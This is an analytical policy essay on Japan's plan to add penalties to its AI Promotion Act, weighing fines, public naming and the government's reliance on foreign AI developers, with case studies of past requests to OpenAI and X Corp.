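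The threat also takes a long time to carry out. The government outlined its draft amendment almost 15 months after the Act came fully into force, and it still has to submit a bill to the Diet. A company that ignored guidance in September 2025 could have released several new models before any new duty applied to it.

### How the review reached penalties

By May 2026, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had raised the possibility of fines. Its AI white paper combined voluntary guidelines with binding law and called for stronger enforcement under the Act, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026). The government set up the working group in October, citing concern that highly capable AI could endanger lives through misuse or unexpected behaviour.

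At the first meeting, on 28 October, Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, told members that the problem was no longer a simple choice between tighter and looser regulation. One member observed that Article 16 isn't meant as a sanction. Others urged restraint, according to 日本時事新聞's report on the minutes, arguing that the Act shouldn't try to cover every AI-related risk and that companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether a rule applied to them.

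Before the second meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told an international conference on AI security that Japan would review the Act. On 11 November, officials presented a grid that separated highly capable AI from other AI, and a few specific risks from all others. They saw a strong need for binding law only where highly capable AI posed one of those specific risks. For that case they proposed a safety duty, reports to the government, recommendations, and orders, with penalties for disobeying the orders. According to IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), Kyodo News reported that the government wanted a way to deal with malicious companies that refuse to discuss a problem.

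A week later, on 18 November, members received an outline of the group's report, the same document that recorded the failed inquiries. According to 日本時事新聞's detailed account, the group wanted to keep Japan's policy of promoting AI and thought it wrong to regulate AI development or use in general. The group limited the new rules to AI that could seriously disrupt society, either because criminals use it for cyberattacks or terrorism or because it behaves unexpectedly.

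The skeleton also set out what the group called "indirect" penalties. The government would punish a company for failing to report or to follow officials' instructions, but not for having poor safeguards or for anything else it did in developing AI.

The draft amendment followed on 27 November. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), it would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, and would let the government make recommendations, issue orders and punish companies that disobey them. The government wants to finish the bill early. In *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, Faisal (2026) expects it to reach the Diet in the 2027 ordinary session, which usually opens in January.

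### From a safety duty to a penalty

The table compares the proposed steps with the law in force.

| Step | Draft amendment | Law in force |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duty | Providers of highly capable AI must take protective measures | None |
| Incident report | Providers must report serious incidents | General duty to cooperate |
| Recommendation | Officials tell a provider to correct weak safeguards | Guidance with no legal effect |
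| Public naming | Possible if a company ignores a recommendation or order (reported by Faisal) | No set procedure |
| Order | Binding | None |
| Penalty | For disobeying an order or failing to report | None |

The duty would require companies to make their AI refuse questions about cyberattack methods or how to make biological weapons, and to stop it from straying into other companies' servers, according to a Kyodo report relayed in IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026). This would give officials a fairly specific standard to cite. The government's current guidelines leave "appropriateness" undefined and set no mandatory standards, according to Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026).

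The working group also wanted officials to be able to collect information quickly when serious harm has occurred or may occur. This would settle the doubt about whether Article 16 covers a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Faisal adds that officials could inspect a company's premises, that false reports would carry a penalty, and that AISI would assess whether safeguards were adequate.

The sequence is weak because a company can ignore the recommendation, wait for the order and then obey it without paying anything. If a risky feature earns a developer $1 million a week and the order comes 12 weeks after the recommendation, the developer keeps $12 million by waiting. The Diet had just dealt with a similar problem in data protection law, where businesses could stop when told to and keep the money. The reports on the draft amendment mention no such correction.

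A developer benefits even more from waiting when the dispute concerns a release. By the time an order arrived, the model could have been on sale for weeks, and if the developer had published the weights, nobody could recall them. Some members had raised emergency orders and penalties that need no earlier order, but the working group preferred indirect penalties, which favour a process that gives a company time to respond. Allowing that time is sensible when a safety assessment is incomplete, but much less so when a model is already helping people attack hospitals.

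### The size of the fine

Faisal puts the maximum fine at ¥100 million (about $628,000) and the maximum prison term for individuals at one year. These figures are provisional. The skeleton contained no amounts, and neither Jiji nor Kyodo gives any in its account of the draft amendment. They are plausible, though, because Japan's data protection law has had the same maximums for disobeying an order since a 2020 amendment.

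The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, which includes every large developer. The working group's papers also list a maximum penalty of $1 million under American state laws such as California's.

| | Japan (reported) | California | European Union |
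|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for OpenAI ($50 billion a year) | $628,000 | $1 million | $1.5 billion |
| Time OpenAI takes to earn it | 7 minutes | 11 minutes | 11 days |
| Maximum for Anthropic ($67.8 billion a year) | $628,000 | $1 million | $2 billion |
| Time Anthropic takes to earn it | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | 11 days |

Avoiding a maximum fine of $628,000 wouldn't justify buying even the $1 million filter in the worked example, let alone accepting the two-week delay. The government would have to impose the maximum more than 300 times to match the cost of that delay. Both this maximum and California's are far too small to give a developer a financial reason to obey, though Japan could argue that it is in line with California, where many frontier developers are based.

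The fine would matter more to a small company. For a Japanese start-up with yearly revenue of $10 million, it would be about 6% of sales. In 2025 the government left penalties out partly because it feared that they would make Japanese companies too cautious, and a low fixed maximum is hardest on those companies. The draft's limits on who it covers should exclude most of them.

The effect of the prison term is harder to assess. Executives in San Francisco have little reason to fear a Japanese jail unless they travel there. A manager in Tokyo might worry more, but seldom decides how the company trains its models. If prosecutors could charge local managers, those managers would at least press headquarters much harder for an answer.

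### Whether publicity would remain the larger cost

In the worked example, a notice costs the developer $100 million in Japanese sales, about 160 times the reported fine. Publicity would therefore still cost the developer more than the fine after the amendment, unless the notice reduced its Japanese sales for a year by 0.03% or less.

The amendment could still make publicity more powerful. If the new law let officials name any company that ignored a recommendation, it would give them the clear legal authority that Article 16 does not, and an obvious time to use it. If this raised the chance of a notice from one in ten to nine in ten, the expected loss in Japan would rise from $10 million to $90 million. That $80 million increase would affect the developer's decision far more than the fine would.

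Customers may also take a breach of the law more seriously than a refusal to follow guidance. A bank's compliance department can overlook a disagreement about guidance, but it may have to explain why the bank still buys from a supplier that is disobeying a government order. If defying an order were certain to cost the developer 10% of its Japanese sales for a year, it would lose $200 million, slightly more than the two-week delay would cost.

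On those figures, an order could succeed where a notice under the current Act would fail. But it is unclear whether officials could order a delay. The reported duties concern a model's safeguards, and the working group didn't want to regulate development. An order to repair a filter seems much more likely than an order to delay a model, and a good filter may be cheap enough that the developer would have added it under the current law.

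### What the companies asked for

The companies that addressed the working group disagreed more about whom rules should bind than about whether to have them. Anthropic's Japanese arm supported binding rules, but only for developers of the most advanced models. It also wanted its reports under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme that began with the G7 countries, to count towards any legal duty to report.

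Google advised against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that companies must meet before offering a model. It wanted any incident reporting to fit existing rules on cyber incidents. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every business, regardless of its size, its country of origin or whether it publishes its model weights.

SB Intuitions, an AI developer owned by SoftBank, was more worried about foreign competitors. It argued that developers in Japan would carry most of the burden if the law did not cover services from companies or servers abroad. It also asked officials to request only the information they need and to avoid excessive demands for trade secrets.

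Each company had something to gain from its position. Reporting rules would burden Anthropic less than its more secretive rivals. Google's request about open weights would bring competitors such as Moonshot under the rules, and SB Intuitions would benefit if American companies had to follow the same rules as it did. Their arguments may still be right, but because Anthropic stood to gain, its support for binding rules is weak evidence that it would accept an order it disliked.

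The working group's skeleton met many of these requests by proposing to align the rules with foreign law, protect trade secrets, avoid duplicate reports and cover foreign services. Google's request to avoid duties before release matters most for the strong form of the claim. If the government grants it, the new law would apply only after a developer had already decided when to release its model.

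### Orders against a company abroad

The working group thought a foreign service should "naturally" fall under the law if people in Japan use it to a certain extent. Kyodo reports that the draft amendment covers providers with a certain number of users in Japan, though the government has not yet set the threshold. Faisal names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek as companies that could be covered.

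A Japanese law can cover a foreign developer, but collecting a fine from it is harder. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's criminal penalties, so Japan could not expect an American court to collect its fine. It would have to rely on the company's money, offices and people in Japan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have a presence there, and a fine of $628,000 is small enough that they would probably pay it. A company with no office or assets in Japan could ignore the fine, leaving a public notice as the only remaining measure.

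Large foreign companies sometimes comply with a Japanese legal duty even when the penalty is trivial. The Companies Act requires a foreign company that does continuing business in Japan to register and appoint a representative there. Many American technology companies had not done so. In 2022 the government pressed dozens of them to register and threatened small fines, and several, including Google and Meta, did. Their lawyers presumably didn't want to defend an open breach of the law. Registration is a small burden, so this is decent evidence that a legal duty can get a developer to file a report or add a filter, but poor evidence that it can get one to delay a release.

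Officials might also try to act through the Japanese companies that resell foreign models or build them into their own products. But the working group thought the provider of the underlying AI should be responsible for its safety, and was wary of giving the same duties to companies that merely use it. That is fair to the resellers, who can't retrain the model, though officials lose a convenient way to put pressure on the foreign developer.

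Open-weight models are the hardest case. A developer in another country can publish a model's weights without providing any service in Japan, and Japanese users can run the model on their own computers. The users would then be the only people in Japan the government could order to do anything, and the draft does not cover users. Members of the working group also asked what to do when nobody knows who developed such a model.

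### Whether the soft approach failed

One reading of the review is that the government tried reputational enforcement for a year and found that it didn't work. Some of its inquiries had failed, and the working group concluded that the government needed powers backed by penalties.

That evidence shows that the government failed to get information. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of publicity, which the government hardly tried. The businesses that refused to cooperate stayed anonymous, so nobody knows whether naming them would have produced answers. The results therefore can't show that the threat of naming is weak, although they may show that officials are reluctant to use it.

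A more charitable reading is that the soft stage worked as intended. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect a state to begin with persuasion, note who refuses, and then escalate. The Act had a review clause from the start, and the refusals gave the working group a concrete reason to ask for stronger rules. The proposed rules are also narrow and leave the rest of the Act's approach in place, which looks more like adding upper levels to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid than abandoning it.

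This reading also has a problem. If the soft stage had built the case for penalties, the working group should have been able to cite findings from the Article 16 inquiries. According to the published accounts, it instead cited the lack of answers, the growing danger of AI-assisted attacks, and the laws of California and the European Union. It could have cited most of this even if the Act had never existed. The ruling party was also already discussing fines in May, five months before the group first met.

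Outside events therefore probably did more to bring about the draft amendment than the success or failure of guidance. Review clauses are routine in Japanese statutes, so this one is weak evidence that anyone in 2025 was planning a stricter stage.

The pending bill may nevertheless strengthen guidance that officials give now. A developer that refuses a request in December 2026 can expect ministers to cite the refusal when they defend the bill in the Diet, and the same officials may be able to issue it orders in 2027. That gives it some reason to answer their questions and fix problems that are easy to fix. But if the fine stays at ¥100 million, the developer has little more reason than before to postpone releasing a model.

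## Whether the government can act against companies it relies on

The threat of a public notice deters a developer only if the developer expects ministers to carry it out, and it might well expect them to keep quiet. Japan buys foreign models for its civil servants, wants far more people to use AI, and depends on a few American companies for help in finding weaknesses in its banks' software. A threat to criticise a developer is weak if the government is the more dependent of the two.

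### Targets for AI use

The AI Promotion Act requires a national plan. The government's draft of the first plan aimed to raise the share of the public using AI to 50% and eventually to 80%, and to attract about ¥1 trillion of private investment, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* (2025). The starting share of users was 26.7%, according to Azernews' *Tokyo targets major leap in AI use* (2025).

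The cabinet approved a second plan on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) has no percentage target and leaves the choice of indicators for later. A panel is due to choose them by the end of March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026). The plan says that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment.

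The same article gives adoption rates by industry from a July 2025 survey of 96,156 workers. The share whose workplace used or was testing generative AI was 46.8% in information and communications, 38.5% in finance, 30.5% in manufacturing, 25.6% in government, 12.4% in transport and 8.9% in medical and social care.

Officials who have to increase these figures have a reason not to scare people away from AI. But a bank that switches from OpenAI to Google still counts as a user, so a notice about one company's conduct need not reduce the number of users. Officials have a stronger reason to hold back a notice about a fault in every leading model. Even then, holding it back may not increase adoption much, since the government itself blamed low use partly on public unease.

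### Gennai and its suppliers

The Digital Agency, which leads the central government's digital projects, runs a generative AI service for civil servants called Gennai. The agency opened a pilot to about 100,000 staff on 29 May 2026 and aims to reach about 180,000, according to its *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for “Government AI GENAI” Targeting 180,000 Employees*. Apolitical reports that the pilot covers all 39 national agencies and runs until March 2027. In an earlier trial inside the Digital Agency, about 80% of the staff surveyed felt that Gennai had helped their work.

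American companies supply much of the technology. On 2 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a "strategic collaboration" with the agency and described Gennai as powered by its models. The Japan Times reported that the agency would let its own staff use OpenAI's tools and was considering developing an app with the company. The agency planned to encourage other ministries to adopt the services as early as fiscal 2026. By July 2026, Gennai also offered Amazon's Nova Lite and several Anthropic models, according to eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova*.

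Anthropic has its own agreement with the government, a memorandum of cooperation on evaluating AI that it signed with AISI in October 2025. AISI needs a developer's consent to test a model before release, so it could lose the chance to run such tests if relations worsen.

The government is a small customer for either company. At $20 a month each, the price of an individual ChatGPT subscription, accounts for 180,000 staff would cost it about $43 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of OpenAI's revenue and less than a quarter of the cost of the two-week delay in the worked example. The threat of losing the whole account could easily justify a $1 million filter, but not the delay.

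Gennai doesn't make the government very dependent on any one supplier either. It already offers models from several companies, so the agency could remove one and keep the service running. Civil servants might find the replacement worse at drafting answers for the Diet, but that inconvenience would give the government little reason to keep quiet about a dangerous model.

### Early access for cyber defence

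The government's dependence on these companies for cyber defence is more serious. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company at first let only about 50 organisations use it. An attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws, so defenders want to search their own systems before such models spread.

Japan's government responded in May with Project YATA-Shield, a set of measures urging infrastructure operators, agencies and software vendors to strengthen their defences with advanced AI (Sakamaki, 2026, *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats*). The second AI plan commits the government to checking its own critical systems with frontier models. In November the government added a $63 million package that includes an AI-powered team to test for vulnerabilities (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Japan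 Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks*).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each given or offered Japan special access to their AI. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded access on 2 June. Reuters' *OpenAI gives Japan banks access to latest model, Japan's finance minister says* and Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* report the other two cases.

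| Developer | Model or tool | Recipients in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos | The government and several financial institutions |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Some financial institutions |
| Google (offered) | Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber and CodeMender | Government agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators |

Japan can protect some of its software without early access. If an American company finds and fixes a flaw in software sold worldwide, Japanese users get the fix too. But nobody abroad is likely to check a system built for one Japanese bank or ministry. Early access could help a great deal with those systems, though only for the months until both attackers and defenders can download comparable open-weight models.

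A developer would be unlikely to cut Japan off over a critical notice. An Anthropic executive promised full cooperation on cyber defence at a meeting in Tokyo, according to Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos* (2026), and withdrawing protection from banks in a dispute over guidance would harm the company more than the notice would. More plausibly, a developer could give Japan later access to its next model, since early access is a favour and the developer would not have to give a reason for the delay. Officials who worry about this may soften a notice even if nobody has threatened them.

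### Washington's control over access

Japan's access also depends on the American government. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to tell Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama that Japan would get Mythos, saying on 12 May that it would have access within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). The US government later suspended foreign nationals' access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over national security concerns, Zawya reported. By 30 June OpenAI had also restricted a new model after a review by the Trump administration, according to Japan Herald's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review*.

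In a similar case, Britain's AI minister had to confirm that the country would keep its early access to the latest US AI models for safety testing after reports that the White House had restricted it, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. In August, experts advising Japan's government on national security warned that foreign AI services might be suspended or used to extract data, according to the OECD's *Japan Assesses Risks of Relying on Foreign AI for National Security* (2026).

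These episodes weaken the case for deference to developers. Japan hadn't provoked the suspension by criticising Anthropic, and flattering the company would not have prevented it. If the main danger is a decision by the US government, ministers gain little by going easy on a developer, unless the White House would take the developer's side.

Acting against an American AI company might start a trade dispute, because President Donald Trump has treated foreign rules for American technology companies as a trade matter. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Japan had just agreed to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs on its cars and other goods, so it has a lot to lose from such a dispute.

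Japan has acted against American technology companies despite this pressure. On 15 April 2025, as Japan's negotiator prepared for tariff talks in Washington, the Japan Fair Trade Commission ordered Google to stop requiring phone makers to favour its search engine and browser. A law opening up Apple's and Google's app stores took full effect in December 2025, as planned.

Those cases are decent evidence that trade pressure doesn't stop Japan from acting, but they apply only partly to AI. The Fair Trade Commission is independent by law and was enforcing a statute. Guidance under Article 16 comes from the Cabinet Office, which answers to the prime minister, and no law specifies when a notice must follow. A trade minister could therefore ask for a delay without anyone breaking a rule. There is no clear public evidence that the US government has asked Japan to be lenient with an AI developer,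 though such a request would probably be private.

### Domestic models and "AI sovereignty"

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's answer to dependence is "AI sovereignty". Its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), published in May, uses the term to mean a middle course between producing everything at home and relying entirely on others. In defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and advanced research, the party wants Japan to have replaceable systems that can survive a cut-off. In other fields, it wants Japan to use the world's best technology freely. The cabinet adopted much the same idea in July, promising to avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company".

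The government has also increased its AI budget, from ¥196.9 billion in fiscal 2025 to ¥502.7 billion in fiscal 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*. About ¥456 billion of this is for developing AI and ¥44 billion for using it. The largest item, ¥387.3 billion (about $2.4 billion), pays for foundation models meant for robots and other machines. Dataconomy's *Japan’s $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI* (2025) describes a five-year programme to build models.

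OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 alone was more than four times that largest item. The white paper still aims for a system for AI agents on a par with the world's top models by 2027, which looks very ambitious. A model a year behind the leaders is more plausible, given how closely Chinese developers have followed on smaller budgets. That would be good enough for most paperwork, but it wouldn't replace early access to the best model for finding software flaws.

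The Digital Agency has begun testing domestic models for office work. Three of them, from NTT Data, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks, run on a Japanese cloud service. Between September and November, staff were to compare these models' answers with those of other models in Gennai without knowing which was which, according to the agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. The results will inform purchasing from fiscal 2027. If civil servants can't tell the difference, or don't mind it, the agency will be able to drop a foreign supplier with little loss.

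For cyber defence, Japan probably benefits more from having several suppliers than from having a Japanese one. With access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, it could criticise one company and still use the other two if that company withdrew access. But all three are American, so this would not protect Japan if the US government restricted access. A downloaded open-weight model can't be switched off from abroad, but the best ones are Chinese, which raises a different concern for a security agency.

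Japan also supplies equipment and materials that the AI industry needs. According to the white paper, Japanese companies hold 28% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, 53% for silicon wafers and 78% for photoresist, a light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. This gives Washington a reason to treat Japan well. But restricting these exports would be far too indiscriminate a response to a dispute over a safety assessment, because withholding wafers would hurt Japanese exporters and chipmakers long before it hurt Anthropic.

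### What the government can demand as a buyer

A purchasing contract can give officials rights that Article 16 can't. It could legally oblige a supplier to hand over test results, report incidents within three days and allow an inspection, and could let the ministry stop paying if the supplier refused. But the contract covers only the service the ministry buys, and if the ministry buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic may not be a party to the contract.

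The government would get more from these terms if other buyers copied them. The Digital Agency is releasing part of Gennai as open-source software so that local governments can use it, and Japan has about 1,700 municipalities. Developers also value the government as a reference customer, which is presumably why OpenAI announced its collaboration so prominently. A bank that sees ministries using a model may take that as a sign that the model is safe. Losing that endorsement could cost a developer more than the government pays it.

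There is some evidence that purchasing conditions work. Ministries normally choose cloud services from a list of those that have passed a government security assessment, and OpenAI has said that it is working towards certification. But certification helps the company sell more, whereas a condition that delayed its next model would reduce its sales.

Official guidance seems to have little effect on government purchasing so far. Ministries buy generative AI under a Digital Agency guideline of 27 May 2025, which provides checklists for choosing suppliers and drafting contracts. The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act the following day, so the original guideline is unlikely to have covered how buyers should treat a company that ignored guidance under Article 16. The agency could add a question about this without a new law, but it would have to ask every bidder, because Japan and the United States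 both belong to a World Trade Organization agreement that limits discrimination against foreign suppliers.

In December 2018, Japanese ministries agreed on purchasing rules that in practice shut out Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, without naming either company. This shows that the government can stop buying from a large foreign firm, and that it may prefer to do so without a public accusation. The United States had been urging its allies to avoid Huawei, so the case is weak evidence that Japan would exclude an American developer.

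### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The United States has shown that a government can punish an AI company whose products it uses. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

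The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The firm also reports that the appeals court accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

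The Pentagon could risk a dispute with Anthropic because it had other American suppliers and legal powers in the company's home country. Japan could drop Claude from Gennai, but it can't do much to Anthropic's business outside Japan. Japan's closest equivalent to the Pentagon's legal powers is a 2022 economic security law that lets ministers screen important equipment and software at infrastructure companies. Ministers can order changes only to prevent sabotage from abroad, so they couldn't use the law to respond to an incomplete safety assessment.

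The punishment also probably did not work. Anthropic went to court instead of giving way, and it listed its shares in November with the designation still in force. If the company could resist the world's largest military buyer on a matter of principle, it could presumably resist the Cabinet Office. The Pentagon was also using its power as a buyer to try to remove a developer's restrictions, and a Japanese ministry that badly wanted a capable model might be tempted to do the same.

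### Signs of deference and independence

Japan's record so far contains no clear test. The government publicly criticised X Corp over Grok, but xAI isn't named as a supplier in the accounts of Gennai or of early access for cyber defence. The draft amendment would cover the main suppliers, which is a weak sign of independence because Anthropic asked for binding rules. Another sign is the ruling party's white paper, in which the party urges the Cabinet Office to demand explanations from AI services that often produce infringing material, and to use its powers under the Act against them. But the party also calls for the government to work with developers on cyber defence, and doesn't say what should happen if the two aims conflict.

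Officials normally start with a private request, and publishing the details of an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers, so a private request isn't in itself a sign of deference. How officials respond to a refusal is more revealing. It would look like deference if they sent a second private letter to a company that supplies Gennai after publicly naming a non-supplier for a similar fault. It would also look like deference if they published a notice only after the next agreement on early access was signed.

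The clearest sign of independence would be a notice about Anthropic, OpenAI or Google while ministries were still using that company's models. The evidence would be stronger if the Digital Agency also suspended the model until the company answered. Outsiders can't see private requests, so they may never learn of cases where officials backed down. The Cabinet Office could partly fix this by publishing each year how many times it gave guidance to government suppliers and to other companies, and how many in each group had still not complied.

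## What developers did when Japan asked them to change

Japan has publicly asked large AI developers to change something at least four times since 2023. The privacy regulator warned OpenAI about personal data in 2023. The Cabinet Office complained to OpenAI about anime characters in 2025 and to X Corp about Grok's sexual images in January 2026. In August 2026 it asked every generative AI business serving Japan to disclose how it trains its models. In most of these cases a developer did at least part of what Japan wanted, but the dates suggest Japan's request was seldom the reason.

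### The 2023 privacy warning to OpenAI

On 2 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's launch, the Personal Information Protection Commission published a warning to OpenAI. It told the company not to collect sensitive information, such as medical histories, without people's consent. It also told OpenAI to keep such information out of its training data as far as it could and to remove any that got in. The commission wanted the company to explain in Japanese what it used personal data for. It hadn't found a breach, but said it might take further action.

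The commission, unlike the Cabinet Office, could have gone on to issue a binding order, so this case isn't a pure test of reputational enforcement.

Italy's privacy regulator had already gone further. At the end of March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country until 28 April. The most visible privacy change of that spring came on 25 April, more than five weeks before Japan's warning, when OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training.

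OpenAI's response to the Japanese requests is harder to determine. Its privacy policy is now available in Japanese, but also in many other languages, so the company might well have translated it anyway. Filtering medical histories out of the training data would be a real change in how OpenAI builds models, but outsiders can't see whether it happened. The commission doesn't appear to have followed up with a public recommendation or order. A developer that had waited would have got much of what it wanted, because the Diet relaxed the rule on sensitive information in July 2026.

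### Sora 2 and Japanese characters

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. The Decoder reported that users were soon sharing clips that closely resembled *Dragon Ball*, *Bleach* and *Spirited Away*. OpenAI's policy was opt-out, so copyright owners had to ask the company to exclude their characters.

OpenAI announced a change of policy before the Japanese government made its request or publicly named the company. On 4 October OpenAI's Sam Altman promised in a blog post to give rights holders more detailed control "in the near future", according to Ground News' *Japanese Government Makes Formal Request For OpenAI To Stop Copyright Infringement*. The Cabinet Office contacted OpenAI on 6 October, and Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for intellectual property and AI strategy, told reporters about the request on 10 October, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges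 OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025).

The request could still have made OpenAI move faster or offer more, because Altman's post gave few specifics and The Decoder described the company as still following the opt-out policy after Kiuchi had spoken. But there is no public evidence that it had either effect.

Japanese politicians may also have influenced OpenAI before the formal request. Akihisa Shiozaki, a ruling-party politician who later became the state minister involved in the Act's review, had warned of "serious legal and political problems" and raised the possibility of using Article 16, according to The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2*. If OpenAI saw that warning before 4 October, it could have acted partly to avoid government intervention. Altman's post singled out Japan's creative output for praise, so the company knew that many of the characters came from Japan.

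The AI Promotion Act had been fully in force for five weeks, but the request came from the Cabinet Office's intellectual property staff and wasn't formal guidance under the Act. heise's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos* notes that Japan had no legal basis for compelling the company. Hypebeast's *Irreplaceable Treasures* (2025) reports that officials hinted they would use the Act if OpenAI didn't cooperate. Since Article 16 allows only inquiries and guidance, using it would have meant only a more formal request.

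Kiuchi's criticism did spread outside Japan. He called manga and anime "irreplaceable treasures", and Engadget's *Japan asks OpenAI not to infringe on 'irreplaceable' manga and anime content* picked up the story from the games site IGN, which had found it on the Japanese site ITmedia. Famous cartoon characters probably had a lot to do with that, and a story about a missing safety assessment would not have them.

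Others were pressing OpenAI at the same time. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major American film studios, publicly demanded action on 6 October, the same day as the Cabinet Office's request. Anthropic's settlement with authors a month earlier also gave any developer a reason to take copyright owners' complaints seriously. OpenAI was probably more worried about legal action from Hollywood than about the Cabinet Office, which had no power to fine it.

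OpenAI's promises did not satisfy Japanese rights holders. On 27 October, CODA, a trade body that fights piracy of Japanese works abroad, wrote to the company on behalf of members including Aniplex and Bandai Namco to demand that it stop the unauthorised training of Sora 2 on their works. CODA also objected to the opt-out approach, arguing that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) links the dispute to the government's later code.

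OpenAI could meet the demand on characters much more easily than the demand on training data. It can use a filter to stop users from generating a character, and it already had a similar system that let people decide whether others could use their likeness. Removing Japanese works from the training data could mean training the model again. CODA's legal case on training is also weaker than its case on copied characters, because Japanese copyright law has an exception for machine learning. OpenAI promised control over characters but gave no public sign that it would retrain the model.

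### Grok and the fake sexual images

In the Grok case in January 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X Corp for immediate improvements, and xAI restricted the tool. Several other governments had acted by then, so the restriction may not have been a response to Japan.

| January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | X limits Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok |
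| 11 | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation, and xAI announces limits on editing images of real people |
| 16 | Japan's minister Kimi Onoda publicly criticises X Corp |

Onoda's criticism came two days after xAI's announcement, so it can't have prompted it. The Cabinet Office may have contacted X Corp privately earlier, but X Corp was also under pressure from two national blocks and an investigation by Ofcom, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. X Corp hadn't replied to the Cabinet Office when Onoda spoke, and a company changing its product mainly to satisfy Japan would presumably have told the Japanese government.

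xAI's announcement had a worldwide part and a local part. It stopped all users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also blocked the generation of such images from scratch, but only in places where they were illegal.

The second, local block weakens the case for reputational enforcement, because a developer that applies a filter only where the law requires it gives no weight to guidance. Japan had no national law aimed specifically at sexual deepfakes of adults, so it was unclear whether the block would cover Japanese users at all. Countries with a clear ban more clearly qualified for it, whether or not their ministers had said anything.

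xAI gave up a feature that had become a liability in several markets at once. It didn't withdraw the underlying model or postpone the next one.

### The code on training data

The government adopted its code for generative AI businesses on 25 August 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*. The expert panel behind it had not met since April 2024 when it resumed on 24 October 2025, two weeks after Kiuchi's complaint about Sora 2. The timing suggests the Sora dispute gave the work some urgency, though the panel may have been due to return anyway.

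The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* sets out three principles on a "comply or explain" basis, so a business that doesn't follow one is supposed to explain why publicly. The method comes from Japan's Stewardship Code for institutional investors.

Principle 1 covers general disclosure. A business publishes an outline of its models, the types of data it trained them on and the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) it used. It also reports how it protects copyright, such as by avoiding pirate sites, respecting paywalls and keeping training logs for a time.

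Principle 2 lets a copyright owner who is in a legal dispute, or preparing for one, ask whether a particular web address was in the training data. Principle 3 lets users ask a similar question if they find that something they generated resembles an existing work. None of the three principles requires businesses to reveal trade secrets or sensitive security information.

Principle 2 also covers only information that the business can easily look up. A developer with poor records therefore has less to answer for than one with careful logs, unless customers or copyright owners hold the poor records against it.

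#### Who filed on the first day

The government began accepting filings on 26 October. *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026) lists five businesses that filed that day: Google, SB Intuitions, ABEJA, Truth-Science and By My Side Labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI weren't on the list, but this is only weak evidence of reluctance, because companies were free to file later and the Cabinet Office said that new filings could take time to appear.

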